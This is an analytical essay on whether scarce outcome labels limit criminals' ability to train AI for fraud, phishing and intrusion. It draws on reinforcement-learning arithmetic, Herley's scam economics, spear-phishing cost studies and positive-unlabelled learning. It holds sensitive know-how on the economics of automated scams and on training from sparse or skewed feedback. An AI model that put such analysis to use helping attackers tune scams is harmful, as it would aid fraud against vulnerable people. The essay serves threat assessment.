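# Whether a shortage of outcome labels limits the training of harmful AI capabilities

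## What outcome labels are and why attackers might lack them

Training an AI model for a task requires knowing which attempts at the task worked. An outcome label is a record of whether an attempt achieved its aim. A fraudster who sends 10,000 messages and gets replies from six people would seem to have 10,000 labels: six positive (attempts known to have succeeded) and 9,994 negative (attempts known to have failed).

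A model could learn very little from the six replies. If every message had the same wording, the replies carry no information about wording and only a little about the kind of person who answers. If the fraudster tried two wordings on 5,000 people each and the replies split four to two, that would be hardly any evidence that one wording is better, since two equally good wordings would produce a split at least that uneven about 69% of the time. Only a six-to-nothing split would be unusual, at about 3%. The 9,994 non-replies are even harder to interpret. Some messages went into a spam filter, some to dead addresses, some to people who saw through them and some to people who were busy, and the fraudster's records don't distinguish between these cases. Even the six replies aren't yet successes, because nobody has paid and one of the people who replied may be a police officer.

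Other attackers, meaning anyone who would use a model to cause harm, including criminal groups, terrorists and hostile states, may face a version of this problem. If they do, a shortage of labels could make it harder for them to train models for computer intrusion, fraud, persuasion and weapons work, however much computing power they can buy. The size of the effect depends on what the labels are needed for in training.

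### How labels enter training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large amount of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge but does not specialise it for any task. This stage requires no outcome labels, because the text already contains the next word that the model has to predict. Post-training then refines the model. A specialised model has had further post-training to do one kind of task well.

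The simplest way to specialise a model is imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect examples of the task done well and adjust the model until its output resembles them. Lambert (2025), a textbook on post-training titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as imitating preselected examples. Preselection requires labels, because somebody has to decide which examples were good. The fraudster would train on the six messages that got replies, and the model would pick up whatever they happened to share, including a greeting that had nothing to do with the replies. According to Lambert, a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, though the gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities. At six replies per 10,000 messages, collecting 3,000 successful examples would take five million messages.

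In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts. Each attempt earns a reward, a number that measures how well it went, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Lambert's example is a thermostat that starts out switching the heater on and off at random. It gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and over many rounds it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, without ever being shown a correct example. However, every attempt needs a label, whereas imitation needs only good examples.

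The reward for a language model usually comes from one of two sources. Developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. Its predictions are a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the outcome developers want. Alternatively, a program can check the result, by comparing a sum with the known answer or running code against tests, which makes the reward verifiable. Developers can also use a reward model for rejection sampling, in which the original model generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and developers train the original model to imitate the best.

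The arithmetic of a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes the trouble with rare successes exact. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same problem, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. If $k$ of them succeed, the simplest version of the algorithm gives each attempt the weight

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{k}{G}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. With 4 successes in 16 attempts, each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. With no successes, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems where this keeps happening the "dead zone". Its remedy is to start the model partway through a known solution, so it works only on problems that have one.

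If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all the attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out. For the fraudster, $p$ is 0.0006, so about 99% of groups of 16 would fail entirely. The 10,000 messages make 625 groups, and at most six of those contain a reply. This calculation makes the fraudster's position look slightly better than it is, because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem and each recipient is a different problem. Groups that provide no learning signal are common even in ordinary research. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that a small model practising short programming tasks got no learning signal from 74% of its groups.

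Groups with a single success are not much better, because the useful part of the update then rests on one sample and is mostly noise, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) proves. The signal is strongest when the model succeeds half the time, as *Learning on the Job* (2025) derives for very large groups. Once the algorithm rescales the weights by the spread of the rewards, their average size is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is 1 at a success rate of one half and about 0.05 at the fraudster's rate. Many developers therefore keep only the training problems that their starting model solves 20–80% of the time, according to Lambert. An attacker can also raise the model's success rate by rewarding an easier aim, such as a click instead of a reply, but the reward is then a less direct measure of whether the attack makes money.

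### Rarity, silence and doubt

Attackers might lack feedback in three ways, which need different solutions: they might have too few successes, be unable to see or explain their failures, or not know what they achieved.

Attackers can make up for rare successes by making more attempts. A million messages at the same rate would bring in about 600 replies, enough to tell a moderately better wording from a worse one. A group that makes two attempts a year on a well-defended network cannot make enough attempts to do this. *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that learns to guess passwords. If the attackers want only a few accounts and cannot make many guesses, the program never gets enough data to improve, and hand-written rules would serve them better. The limit on guesses is the only obstacle to learning in this example. The login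 page accepts or refuses each guess at once, so the attackers see every failure and have little reason to doubt a success.

Unanswered messages are harder to learn from, though they need not stop reinforcement learning altogether. A fraudster can wait a week and score every unanswered message as zero. But a message that somebody read and disbelieved then gets the same score as one that a filter blocked because of the sending address, so training will push the model away from wording that was not at fault. Sending more messages averages out some of this noise, but the fraudster still can't tell whether to fix the wording or the address.

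Outcome labels are also scarce in computer intrusion. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that published accounts of software flaws typically give the request that worked and omit the failed ones before it. It puts the ratio of failures to successes at 49 to 1 and argues that models need the failures to tell signal from noise. Attackers could in principle log their own failures, but Mohr, Shaffer and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School found labelled real-world logs scarce even for red teams, the specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. Red teams' tools often record too little. Both groups of researchers made up for the shortage with generated data and were still able to train models.

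Attackers can remain unsure what an attack achieved, however many attacks they run and however much they log. Buchanan and colleagues retell the case of an intruder who broke into computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1986. The staff planted fake files about a missile defence programme, and the intruder spent long enough reading them for technicians to trace the connection to Hanover. The intruder counted those sessions as successes. In a later case from the same report, Chinese hackers reached networks that held plans of the C-17 military cargo aircraft but could not tell which of thousands of files mattered. They sent lists of files to an aviation expert, Su Bin, who marked the names that looked most worth copying. The hackers could buy Su's marks, which were labels of a kind but not ground truth (what really happened, as opposed to a guess or a stand-in measure).

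Ground truth can also arrive too late to be of much use. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), which covers how defenders detect abusive accounts, assumes that 14 to 90 days typically pass between a session and an analyst's confirmed verdict. A simulator has no such delay because its builder decides in advance which accounts are abusive.

### The argument, premise by premise

So far each shortage concerns one attacker alone. A thousand fraudsters with six replies apiece would have 6,000 between them, and so the argument needs a fourth premise, that each attacker has only its own data. It needs a fifth as well, to connect the missing data to harm. Set out in full, with what would defeat each premise, it runs:

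1. Attackers' successes are too rare to train on. This fails for an attacker with enough volume, and for tasks at which attempts often succeed.
2. Attackers cannot see most of their failures or tell what caused them. This fails where the target answers every attempt, as a login page does. It also stops mattering if successes alone can train a useful model.
3. Attackers have no reliable record of what an apparent success achieved. This fails where the aim is something the attacker can check directly, such as money in an account, or where a rough proxy reward trains the model well enough.
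4. Each attacker has only its own data. This fails if attackers pool their records, or if they can buy, steal or download somebody else's.
5. A model that adds much to the harm an attacker can do needs further training on labels from real attempts. This fails if a general-purpose model already does the job, or if a checking program or a simulated victim can replace the real target during training.

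Conclusion: a shortage of outcome labels limits the harmful capabilities that attackers can train.

Any one of the first three premises can spoil training, so an attacker who overcomes rarity may still be left with doubt about the outcomes. Premise 4 mainly supports premise 1. Fraudsters who pool their unanswered messages just have more unanswered messages, although comparing them might show which sending addresses the filters block. Premise 1 also has a circular form that is harder to escape. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) calls it a Catch-22, because an attacker can learn to pick out victims only by finding a lot of them.

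The whole argument depends on premise 5, which is also the easiest premise to overlook. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes threat intelligence indicating that criminals are putting less effort into developing AI and more into sharing tools, prompts and access. *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (CNews, 2026) reports that sellers in Russia pass off ordinary models as hacking software to novice attackers, and that ordinary subscriptions cost 20 to 50 dollars. These sellers may be unable to train anything better, as the argument predicts, or they may have no need to, in which case the shortage of labels may be real but make little difference.

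Computer intrusion gives a separate reason to doubt premise 5. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes the field as "intrinsically digital with a tight feedback loop between AI training and cyber application". When an attack consists of making a computer do something, another computer can often check whether the attack worked.

### The 2020 Georgetown report

*Automating Cyber Attacks*, the source of the password example, is an early and careful argument that a lack of data limits the use of machine learning in cyber attacks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, published it in November 2020. Buchanan and colleagues examined each step of an intrusion, from scouting the target to stealing or destroying data, and asked where machine learning would help. They called the lack of data to learn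 from "a recurring problem in offensive cyber operations". They also noted that a learning system needs a single measurable objective, whereas intruders usually have to trade off aims such as speed and stealth.

According to the report, the shortage was structural. Defenders can watch their own network traffic, devices and user activity, but an attacker has to break in before seeing any of it. By then, in the report's account, the attacker often has enough access that machine learning is redundant. Few large public datasets existed, and although a state could build its own, that would be slow and expensive. Defenders had the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which was trained on antivirus vendors' proprietary data to predict which software flaws attackers would use. Defenders who used it had to fix 76% fewer flaws for the same level of security.

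Much of this concerns data in general, not only outcome labels. In the report's main examples, an attacker without the target organisation's emails cannot imitate how its staff write to each other, and an attacker without its traffic records cannot blend in. An attacker could have both kinds of information about the target and still not know which attempts had worked. CSET's summary also gives a reason for scepticism unrelated to data: existing automation already met many attackers' objectives, so most had no obvious need for machine learning.

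The report was more open to the possibility that reinforcement learning would help attackers. It expected the technique to matter most in the medium to long term, but considered it imprudent to rule out a usable system for attackers within a few years. Researchers had worked since at least 2005 on agents that move from one compromised machine to the next, but many of those agents needed complete knowledge of the network or the exact success rate of each exploit. The report suggested that such agents might become more practical if large real networks could be simulated well enough to train in. It also cautioned that if an accurate simulation takes a lot of data about the target, the attacker would have to break in first to get it, and this still applies.

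All of this predates language models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. The report's examples of success were Pong, Go and StarCraft II. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, from late 2024 and January 2025, as the first models to succeed at training with verifiable rewards. R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and train them further. Its reinforcement learning took about 147,000 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pre-training its base model. By 2026, a single experiment in the field could use 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Models of this kind get much of their practice on problems that a program can mark. In 2020, Buchanan and colleagues could discuss this source of labels only through games and small simulated networks.

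## Rare victims and the cost of finding them

Making up for rare successes with more attempts costs money. In a 2012 paper on Nigerian scam emails, Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out how the rarity of victims and the cost of attempts affect a scammer's profit. He wrote long before language models could hold a conversation with a victim, but the same calculation gives the cost of collecting labels.

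### Choosing whom to attack

Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes hours, and most of them will back out before paying. Herley therefore counts the attack as starting with the correspondence. In a population of $N$ people, $M$ are viable, meaning that an attack on them would succeed and bring the attacker a net gain $G$. If the attacker targets anyone else, he loses the cost of the attack, $C$. The victim density is the viable share of the population, $d = M/N$.

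The attacker can't see who is viable but can score people on what is visible, such as their job or address, and attack everyone above some threshold. The true positive rate, $tp$, is the share of viable people the attacker goes after, and the false positive rate, $fp$, is the share of non-viable people. The expected return is

$$E[R] = N\,\bigl(d \cdot tp \cdot G - (1-d)\cdot fp \cdot C\bigr).$$

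Attacking everyone makes both rates equal to 1, and this pays whenever

$$d > \frac{C}{G+C}.$$

If one person in 100 is viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

Below that density the attacker has to be selective. Lowering the threshold takes in more viable people but also more of the others. A plot of $tp$ against $fp$, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, rises steeply at first, among the most promising people, and then flattens. Profit is highest at the point where the slope of the curve is

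$$\frac{d\,tp}{d\,fp} = \frac{1-d}{d}\cdot\frac{C}{G}.$$

At that point, the gain from the next few viable people only just covers the loss on the non-viable people who come with them.

Herley's main example uses a score that ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time, with $G/C = 9$. If one person in 10 is viable, the best slope is 1, and the attacker attacks 81.8% of the viable people and 18.2% of the rest. Victims then make up 8.18% of the population. If the density falls to one in 100, the best slope rises to 11, and the attacker attacks 34% of the viable people and 1.3% of the rest. Victims then make up 0.34% of the population. The tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims about 24-fold and, by the formula for the return, the profit about 32-fold. The remaining viable people are as easy to fool as before, but reaching each one now means attacking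 more non-viable people, so the attacker leaves most of the viable people alone.

The effect is similar when different targets are vulnerable to different attacks. If the viable people in the second case fell into 20 equal groups, each needing its own attack, the attacker would profitably reach only about 2% of them instead of 34%.

Herley explains the emails the same way. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. The story is so notorious that most people ignore it, so the wording of the email, like the score, screens out people who would have corresponded with the scammer but backed out later.

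### The circular problem

Herley's Catch-22 arises because an attacker needs known victims to build a better score. He suggests that a score with 99% accuracy might require hundreds of them. Suppose that 2,000 people in a population of 200 million are viable victims, or one in 100,000, and that a successful attack brings in 100 times what an attempt costs. On Herley's curves, an attacker whose score has 90% accuracy can profitably reach 0.19% of the viable victims, or about four people. With 99% accuracy, the attacker could reach 32%, or about 640, but four victims are far too few to build that score. If victims were common, the attacker would collect plenty of examples but would need a good score much less.

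The attacker also has to guess the density and the gain. Herley shows that an attacker who overestimates the density tenfold and the gain fivefold, and who mistakes a 90% score for a 99% one, will take in nearly 7,000 times less than expected. Trial and error would correct these guesses, but the attacker probably has only its own trials to learn from.

An attacker may also run out of money before learning anything from the trials. At $20 an attempt, a budget of $10,000 buys 500 attempts. If each succeeds with probability 0.1%, all 500 fail with probability $0.999^{500}$, or about 61% (Herley prints 60.1%). This somewhat overstates the attacker's difficulty, because Herley's 0.1% is the success rate for the least promising person still worth attacking at the best operating point when $G/C = 1{,}000$. On his 90% curve, with one viable person in 10,000, the average success rate across everyone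 attacked is about 0.24%, and 500 attempts would all fail about 30% of the time. An attacker who has failed 500 times therefore still can't tell a bad plan from bad luck.

Scammers can sort people without a trained model. The Nigerian email gets people to sort themselves, and it needs no labelled victims. Criminal syndicates sort by hand in romance-baiting scams, in which a worker befriends the victim for weeks before proposing a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them survivors of trafficking who had been forced to work as scammers. Workers had to find out each target's age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. They dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts.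 Rules like these are cruder than a trained score, but a syndicate can write them before it has any outcome labels.

### How rare paying victims are

Herley had no data on how often scams succeed. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* calls this perhaps the weakest point of his proposal. He counted the emails that scammers send, which may not be the ones that work. The Nigerian story could be popular with beginners who copy it and mostly fail, while a few scammers with other stories make the money. In that case, the story's popularity would be evidence that beginners lack feedback rather than that anyone had found the best wording.

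Some success rates are now available, mostly for cheap mass approaches. In 2008, researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and redirected some of its pharmacy advertisements to a harmless copy of the shop. Nearly 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases, or one in 12.5 million. Even a tiny cost per email matters when buyers are this rare, although Herley treats spam as an attack with almost no cost, for which sorting is pointless. Spam services charged about $80 per million emails at the time and the average purchase was close to $100, so a customer would have needed a sale for every 1.25 million emails to cover the fee, ten times the measured rate. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators were sending the advertisements for themselves and so avoided the retail price.

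Liu, Kappos and colleagues measured much higher rates in *Give and Take* (2024), which studied cryptocurrency giveaway scams that promise to double any coins the victim sends. They matched promotional tweets and YouTube livestreams with payments to the scammers' addresses. They found about one victim per 800 tweets (0.12%) and one per 26,000 livestream views (0.0039%). The two rates aren't comparable because nobody knows how many people saw each tweet. The researchers also had to infer from timing which payments came from which promotion. In total, they counted 927 paying senders and about $4.6 million in payments.

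That would be enough victims for the training set Herley had in mind, if one operation had them all. However, his model gives every victim the same value, while half the money linked to Twitter came from 24 of 671 payments, and half the money linked to YouTube came from 20 of 638. A scammer who wants to find people who pay large sums therefore has perhaps two dozen examples to learn from, even after hundreds of successes.

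### What cheaper attempts change

$C$ is fixed in the model, but automation can lower it. Suppose that a success brings in $2,000. This is realistic, since Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the average scam payment at $2,764 in 2025, up from $782 in 2024, according to Investment Executive. Attacking everyone then breaks even when about 1% of people are viable if each attempt costs $20, and when about 0.01% are viable if each costs $0.20.

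Cheaper attempts also change the circular problem, because an attacker can get labelled victims by attacking people at random and putting up with the failures. Each victim found this way takes $1/d$ attempts on average, so the average net result per victim is

$$G - \frac{1-d}{d}\,C.$$

For 300 victims, at $2,000 each, this comes to:

| Victim density | At $20 an attempt | At $0.20 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
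| 1% | gain of $6,000 | gain of $594,000 |
| 0.1% | loss of $5.4 million | gain of $540,000 |
| 0.01% | loss of $59 million | gain of $60 |
| 0.001% | loss of $599 million | loss of $5.4 million |

At a density of 0.1%, the cheaper attempts let a training set that would have cost millions of dollars pay for itself. The fixed budget is also no longer much of an obstacle, since $10,000 now buys 50,000 attempts and finds about 50 victims. But the circular problem returns at lower densities. Cutting the cost per attempt a hundredfold has almost exactly the same effect as raising the density a hundredfold, which is why the $5.4 million loss appears again two rows further down.

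Language models have made individual steps of phishing cheaper. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. Researching a target and writing a personal email took about 34 minutes by hand, whereas a language model did both for about four cents. Of the people who received the automated emails, 54% clicked a link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam.

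In their cost model, an expert's email takes half an hour of work, an automated one takes a minute plus five cents, and each success brings in $136. At the average American wage, the experts' emails break even if about 13% of targets pay, and the automated emails if about 0.5% do. Their middle estimate is that 1.3% would pay, so the automated emails make money and the experts' emails lose it. This estimate is weakest at the step from a click to a payment, because the researchers found no credible figure for fraud and instead used the rate at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, with a median of 2.35%. At the lowest rate they considered, 0.6%, even the automated emails lose money at American wages. They also left out the work of turning a click into money, which Herley expected to be most of the cost.

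In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) measured the cost of a conversation with a simulated victim. Ten language models played both the buyers and a seller who offers free garden furniture but asks for all or half of a $70 delivery fee in advance. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended in a payment, and running both sides cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. The payment rate can't be generalized to real people, because Squire instructed the simulated buyers to want the furniture and told them what would persuade them to pay. The cost is more informative, although real buyers might take longer to decide. At 1.5 cents per conversation and $35 per payment, the seller would break even if one buyer in about 2,300 paid. This excludes the cost of creating a convincing listing, keeping an account past the marketplace's moderation and moving the money.

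Longer scams are harder to run cheaply. Gressel and colleagues asked insiders about AI from late 2024 into 2025, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. But they named cost as the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model to run the conversations. Model prices have fallen since, so this may no longer be true.

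The division of labour also limits how much money a model could save. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building. The other 13% did everything else, including the final step of taking victims' money, which syndicates reserve for senior specialists. If a model did all the work of the 87% for free and everyone cost the same, labour costs would fall less than eightfold, far short of the hundredfold cut in the table. The cut would be even smaller if the specialists cost more than the trafficked workers.

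Automation might also raise the success rate. In a week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, 22 volunteers each chatted with a person and with a language model, believing both to be human. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners 18%, or about ten people against four. But the sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours of training, while many real scammers have months of practice. If the model's advantage held up, automation would raise the victim density as well as lower the cost, because some people would fall for the model but not for a human scammer.

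In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers concentrate on popular software because finding a flaw takes about as much work in a program with a thousand users as in one with a million. Users of obscure programs are safer for the same reason as the people in Herley's 20 small groups. The researchers had a model search for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It flagged 54, and a check by hand found that 19 were real, three of them serious. The search cost $270, which the researchers considered too much for an attack to be worthwhile in 2025.

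They expected falling prices to solve this, and prices have fallen that way before. GPT-4o mini was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in a collection of emails, at less than a hundredth of the price. More demanding searches cost far more. Finding passwords and card numbers in the email of 150 employees of the energy company Enron cost $60 to $100, but reading all of it closely enough to discover that one of them was having an affair would have cost several thousand dollars. The extra cost might still be worthwhile for blackmail, because a model that reads everything can raise $G$ by finding what a particular victim would pay most to hide.

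Evidence from real scams is more limited. Chainalysis compared scam operations that had paid sellers of AI tools with operations that had not. According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, those that had paid took an average of $3.2 million each, with 35.1 transfers a day, while the others took $719,000, with 3.89 transfers a day. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, Chainalysis interprets the figures as a sign of greater efficiency and possibly a broader reach. Larger operations may be more likely to buy AI tools, so the comparison can't show that the tools caused the difference.

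The figures do fit Herley's model in one respect, though. The operations linked to AI had about nine times as many transfers but only 4.5 times the revenue. If both kinds of operation ran for similar lengths of time, each transfer brought in about half as much. We would expect this if attackers' costs had fallen and they were going after people who were not worth the trouble before. It doesn't seem to be the result of attackers becoming much better at picking out the richest victims.

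Attackers who can make cheap attempts still face limits besides the price of a model. Heiding and colleagues estimated that a sender has to buy a new web domain after about 100 emails, because spam filters start to block the old one. Herley notes that other attackers may go after the same people, which lowers the density of viable targets for everyone. The number of targets is also limited. If one person in 100,000 is viable, a country of two million has only 20 victims. An attacker who contacted everyone there for free would still not have the hundreds of examples that Herley thought a good score might need.

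## What can be learned from successes alone

Even an attacker who can make many attempts will have a few successes and very many failures. How much the attacker can learn from the successes depends on what they know about the failures.

The password-guessing program has a complete log, because the login page shows whether each guess worked. The fraudster's log is ambiguous, because when no one replies, the message may have been blocked or the reader may not have been persuaded. An attacker who hasn't attempted anything yet can see only other people's successful attacks that reached the news or the courts.

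Of these records, only the published successes leave out failures entirely. The complete log contains labelled failures, and the ambiguous log shows what the fraudster tried and how often no reply came. If 3% of messages with one greeting get replies and 1% of messages with another do, the unanswered messages help show which greeting is better, even though the fraudster can't tell why any particular one went unanswered. Published successes don't allow this comparison. If 80% of the frauds in court records began with a message claiming to be from a bank, that opening may work well, or it may just be the one that most fraudsters try.

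### How many attempts a comparison takes

A complete log removes the doubt about failures but doesn't make successes any less rare. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a new version of an attack works better than the old one. If their success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts. The two constants are the conventional ones, for a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. Telling a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes about 200 attempts per version. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. The number of successes hardly changes, though: the attacker would expect about 59 across both versions at the higher rates and about 70 at the lower ones.

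Comparing success rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would cost $940,000 at $20 an attempt, or $9,400 at 20 cents, before counting what the successes bring in. That would test only one change. The cost rises further if silence can mean either that the message failed to persuade or that it was never read. If only one in ten of the people a message would persuade reads it, the visible success rates fall to 0.01% and 0.02%, and each version needs about 235,000 attempts.

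### Successes that leave no mark

Statisticians call a record like the fraudster's positive-unlabelled data, meaning that some successes are labelled and all other outcomes are unknown. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) points out that ecologists have the same problem when they know where people have seen a species but not where it is absent.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how much survives. Let $x$ stand for everything the fraudster recorded about an attempt, such as the wording and the kind of recipient. Count a message as a success if it would have persuaded the recipient to reply, had they read it. The fraudster sees only some of these successes. If every success has the same chance $c$ of leaving a mark, whatever $x$ is, then

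$$P(\text{marked} \mid x) = c \cdot P(\text{success} \mid x).$$

A model that learns to tell marked attempts from all the others therefore gives each attempt a score equal to its true probability of success multiplied by the same constant. These scores rank the attempts correctly, so the fraudster can use the model to choose whom to write to next without having identified any failures.

The base rate, or overall share of successes, is harder to recover. Six replies to 10,000 messages could mean that six people were open to persuasion and all of them replied, or that 60 were and one in ten did. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) makes the general point that a mark can be missing because successes are rare or because successes are rarely marked, and the data alone can't distinguish the two. Elkan and Noto estimate $c$, the chance that a success is marked, as the model's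 average output on marked successes. But their derivation assumes that success is certain for those cases, given $x$. If even the most promising recipients would fall for the message only 10% of the time, the estimate of $c$ is at most a tenth of the true value, and the estimated base rate is at least ten times too high.

Another solution, according to *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), is to label a small random sample by hand. To do this, a fraudster would have to find out what happened to a random set of people who never answered.

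Elkan and Noto tested their method on 2,453 protein records from a specialised database, marked as positive, and 4,906 unmarked records from a general one, of which 348 also belonged in the specialised database. A model trained with every true label was 96.0% accurate. Their best method, which counts each unmarked record as partly positive and partly negative, reached 95.7% using only the marks. The conditions were favourable, since about 88% of the positive records were marked and there were thousands of them. A fraudster with only six replies would have too few positive examples, and reweighting the unanswered messages would not fix that.

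### When the marks are skewed

Most methods for positive-unlabelled data rest on a constant marking rate, according to a survey, *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018). Attackers will often not have one. If the rate depends on the case, $c$ becomes a function $e(x)$, and as *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives,

$$P(\text{marked} \mid x) = e(x) \cdot P(\text{success} \mid x).$$

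Suppose a message would persuade 2% of office workers and 1% of people at home, but company filters let through only 10% of messages while home filters let through 90%. The fraudster gets replies from 0.2% of the office workers and 0.9% of the people at home. A model trained on those replies ranks the people at home as 4.5 times more promising, although the message is half as likely to persuade them. This ranking is correct as long as the fraudster keeps sending through the same filters. It becomes wrong once the fraudster finds another way to reach the office workers, and it is useless for finding out what persuades people.

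Published successes are probably skewed much further. A fraud reaches court only if somebody noticed it, reported it and traced the person responsible, so $e(x)$ is highest for attacks that were later discovered and traced. An attacker who imitates court cases is therefore learning partly from how people get caught. There is also a limit to what a learner can get from positive examples alone. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, a learner needs a minimum number of unlabelled examples however many positive ones it has, and halving the permitted error quadruples that minimum. Attackers can easily get a background sample of ordinary people, but other attackers' failed attempts are seldom published.

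*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) treats an outcome that may not have happened yet as another kind of missing label. In a scam that takes weeks, old attempts have had longer to succeed than recent ones, so a scammer who compares this month's script with last month's without allowing for this will underrate the new script.

The same distinction between constant and skewed marking applies to reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, finds that errors multiply the learning signal by

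$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-},$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of failures that earn a reward by mistake and $\rho^{-}$ is the share of successes that go unrewarded. If the fraudster scores every silence as zero and no failure looks like a success, then $\rho^{+}$ is 0, $\rho^{-}$ is $1-c$, and $J$ is simply $c$. Constant-rate silence makes training slower but doesn't send it in the wrong direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for any $J$ above zero, though it finds that false successes often do more damage than missed ones.

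Skewed errors are far more harmful than random ones. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, corrupted the labels on a model's answers to maths problems and measured whether training would still change the model in the same direction as with true labels. On their scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. Flipping up to 30% of labels at random left the score at about 1. When they instead flipped 20% by a shared rule, picking the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the score fell to 0.29. At 31% it was −0.13, so training would have made the model slightly worse. A spam filter that blocks a particular style of message would also cause errors that follow a shared rule.

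*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) appeared within about a month of each other. The kinds of error they consider partly explain their seemingly opposite conclusions. The first studied controlled random errors and left out persistent blind spots, while the second argues that real errors tend to be systematic and ambiguous.

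Even random errors do more harm when successes are rare. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) trained a small model on school maths with 10% of the verdicts wrong at random. The model kept 91% of the usual improvement in one run and 106% in another, but it could already solve about 18% of the problems before training. At a success rate of 0.1%, the same error rate would produce 111 false successes for every true one. Hou also tried rewarding answers for having the right format, whether or not they were correct. The model learned the format almost perfectly but kept only 16–30% of the improvement. Rewarding clicks as a proxy for payments could fail in the same way.

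### What failures add

An attacker who does know which attempts failed can use them in training or throw them away. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out what each choice does to a language model. The model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one. Suppose it picks word $y$, which had probability $\pi_y$, and the finished attempt earns a reward $R$ of +1 for success or −1 for failure. Training then changes the score of each word $v$ in proportion to

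$$
\begin{cases}
R\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y,\\
-R\,\pi_y\pi_v & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Training on a success raises the probability of the chosen word and lowers that of all the others, including words that would have worked just as well. Training on a failure lowers the probability of the chosen word and raises the others in proportion to the probability they already had. Failures therefore help a model that is already likely to produce good alternatives. If nearly everything the model might write would fail, penalising one bad message mostly makes other bad messages more likely.

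Researchers have compared the two choices on mathematics and similar tasks, where a program can mark every answer. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 competition problems. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained the same model on a much larger set. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, used a counting task and a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

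| Experiment | Before training | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 63.2 | 74.1 | 76.3–76.6 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 23.6 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Chaudhry | 67.3 | 66.9 | 77.8 |

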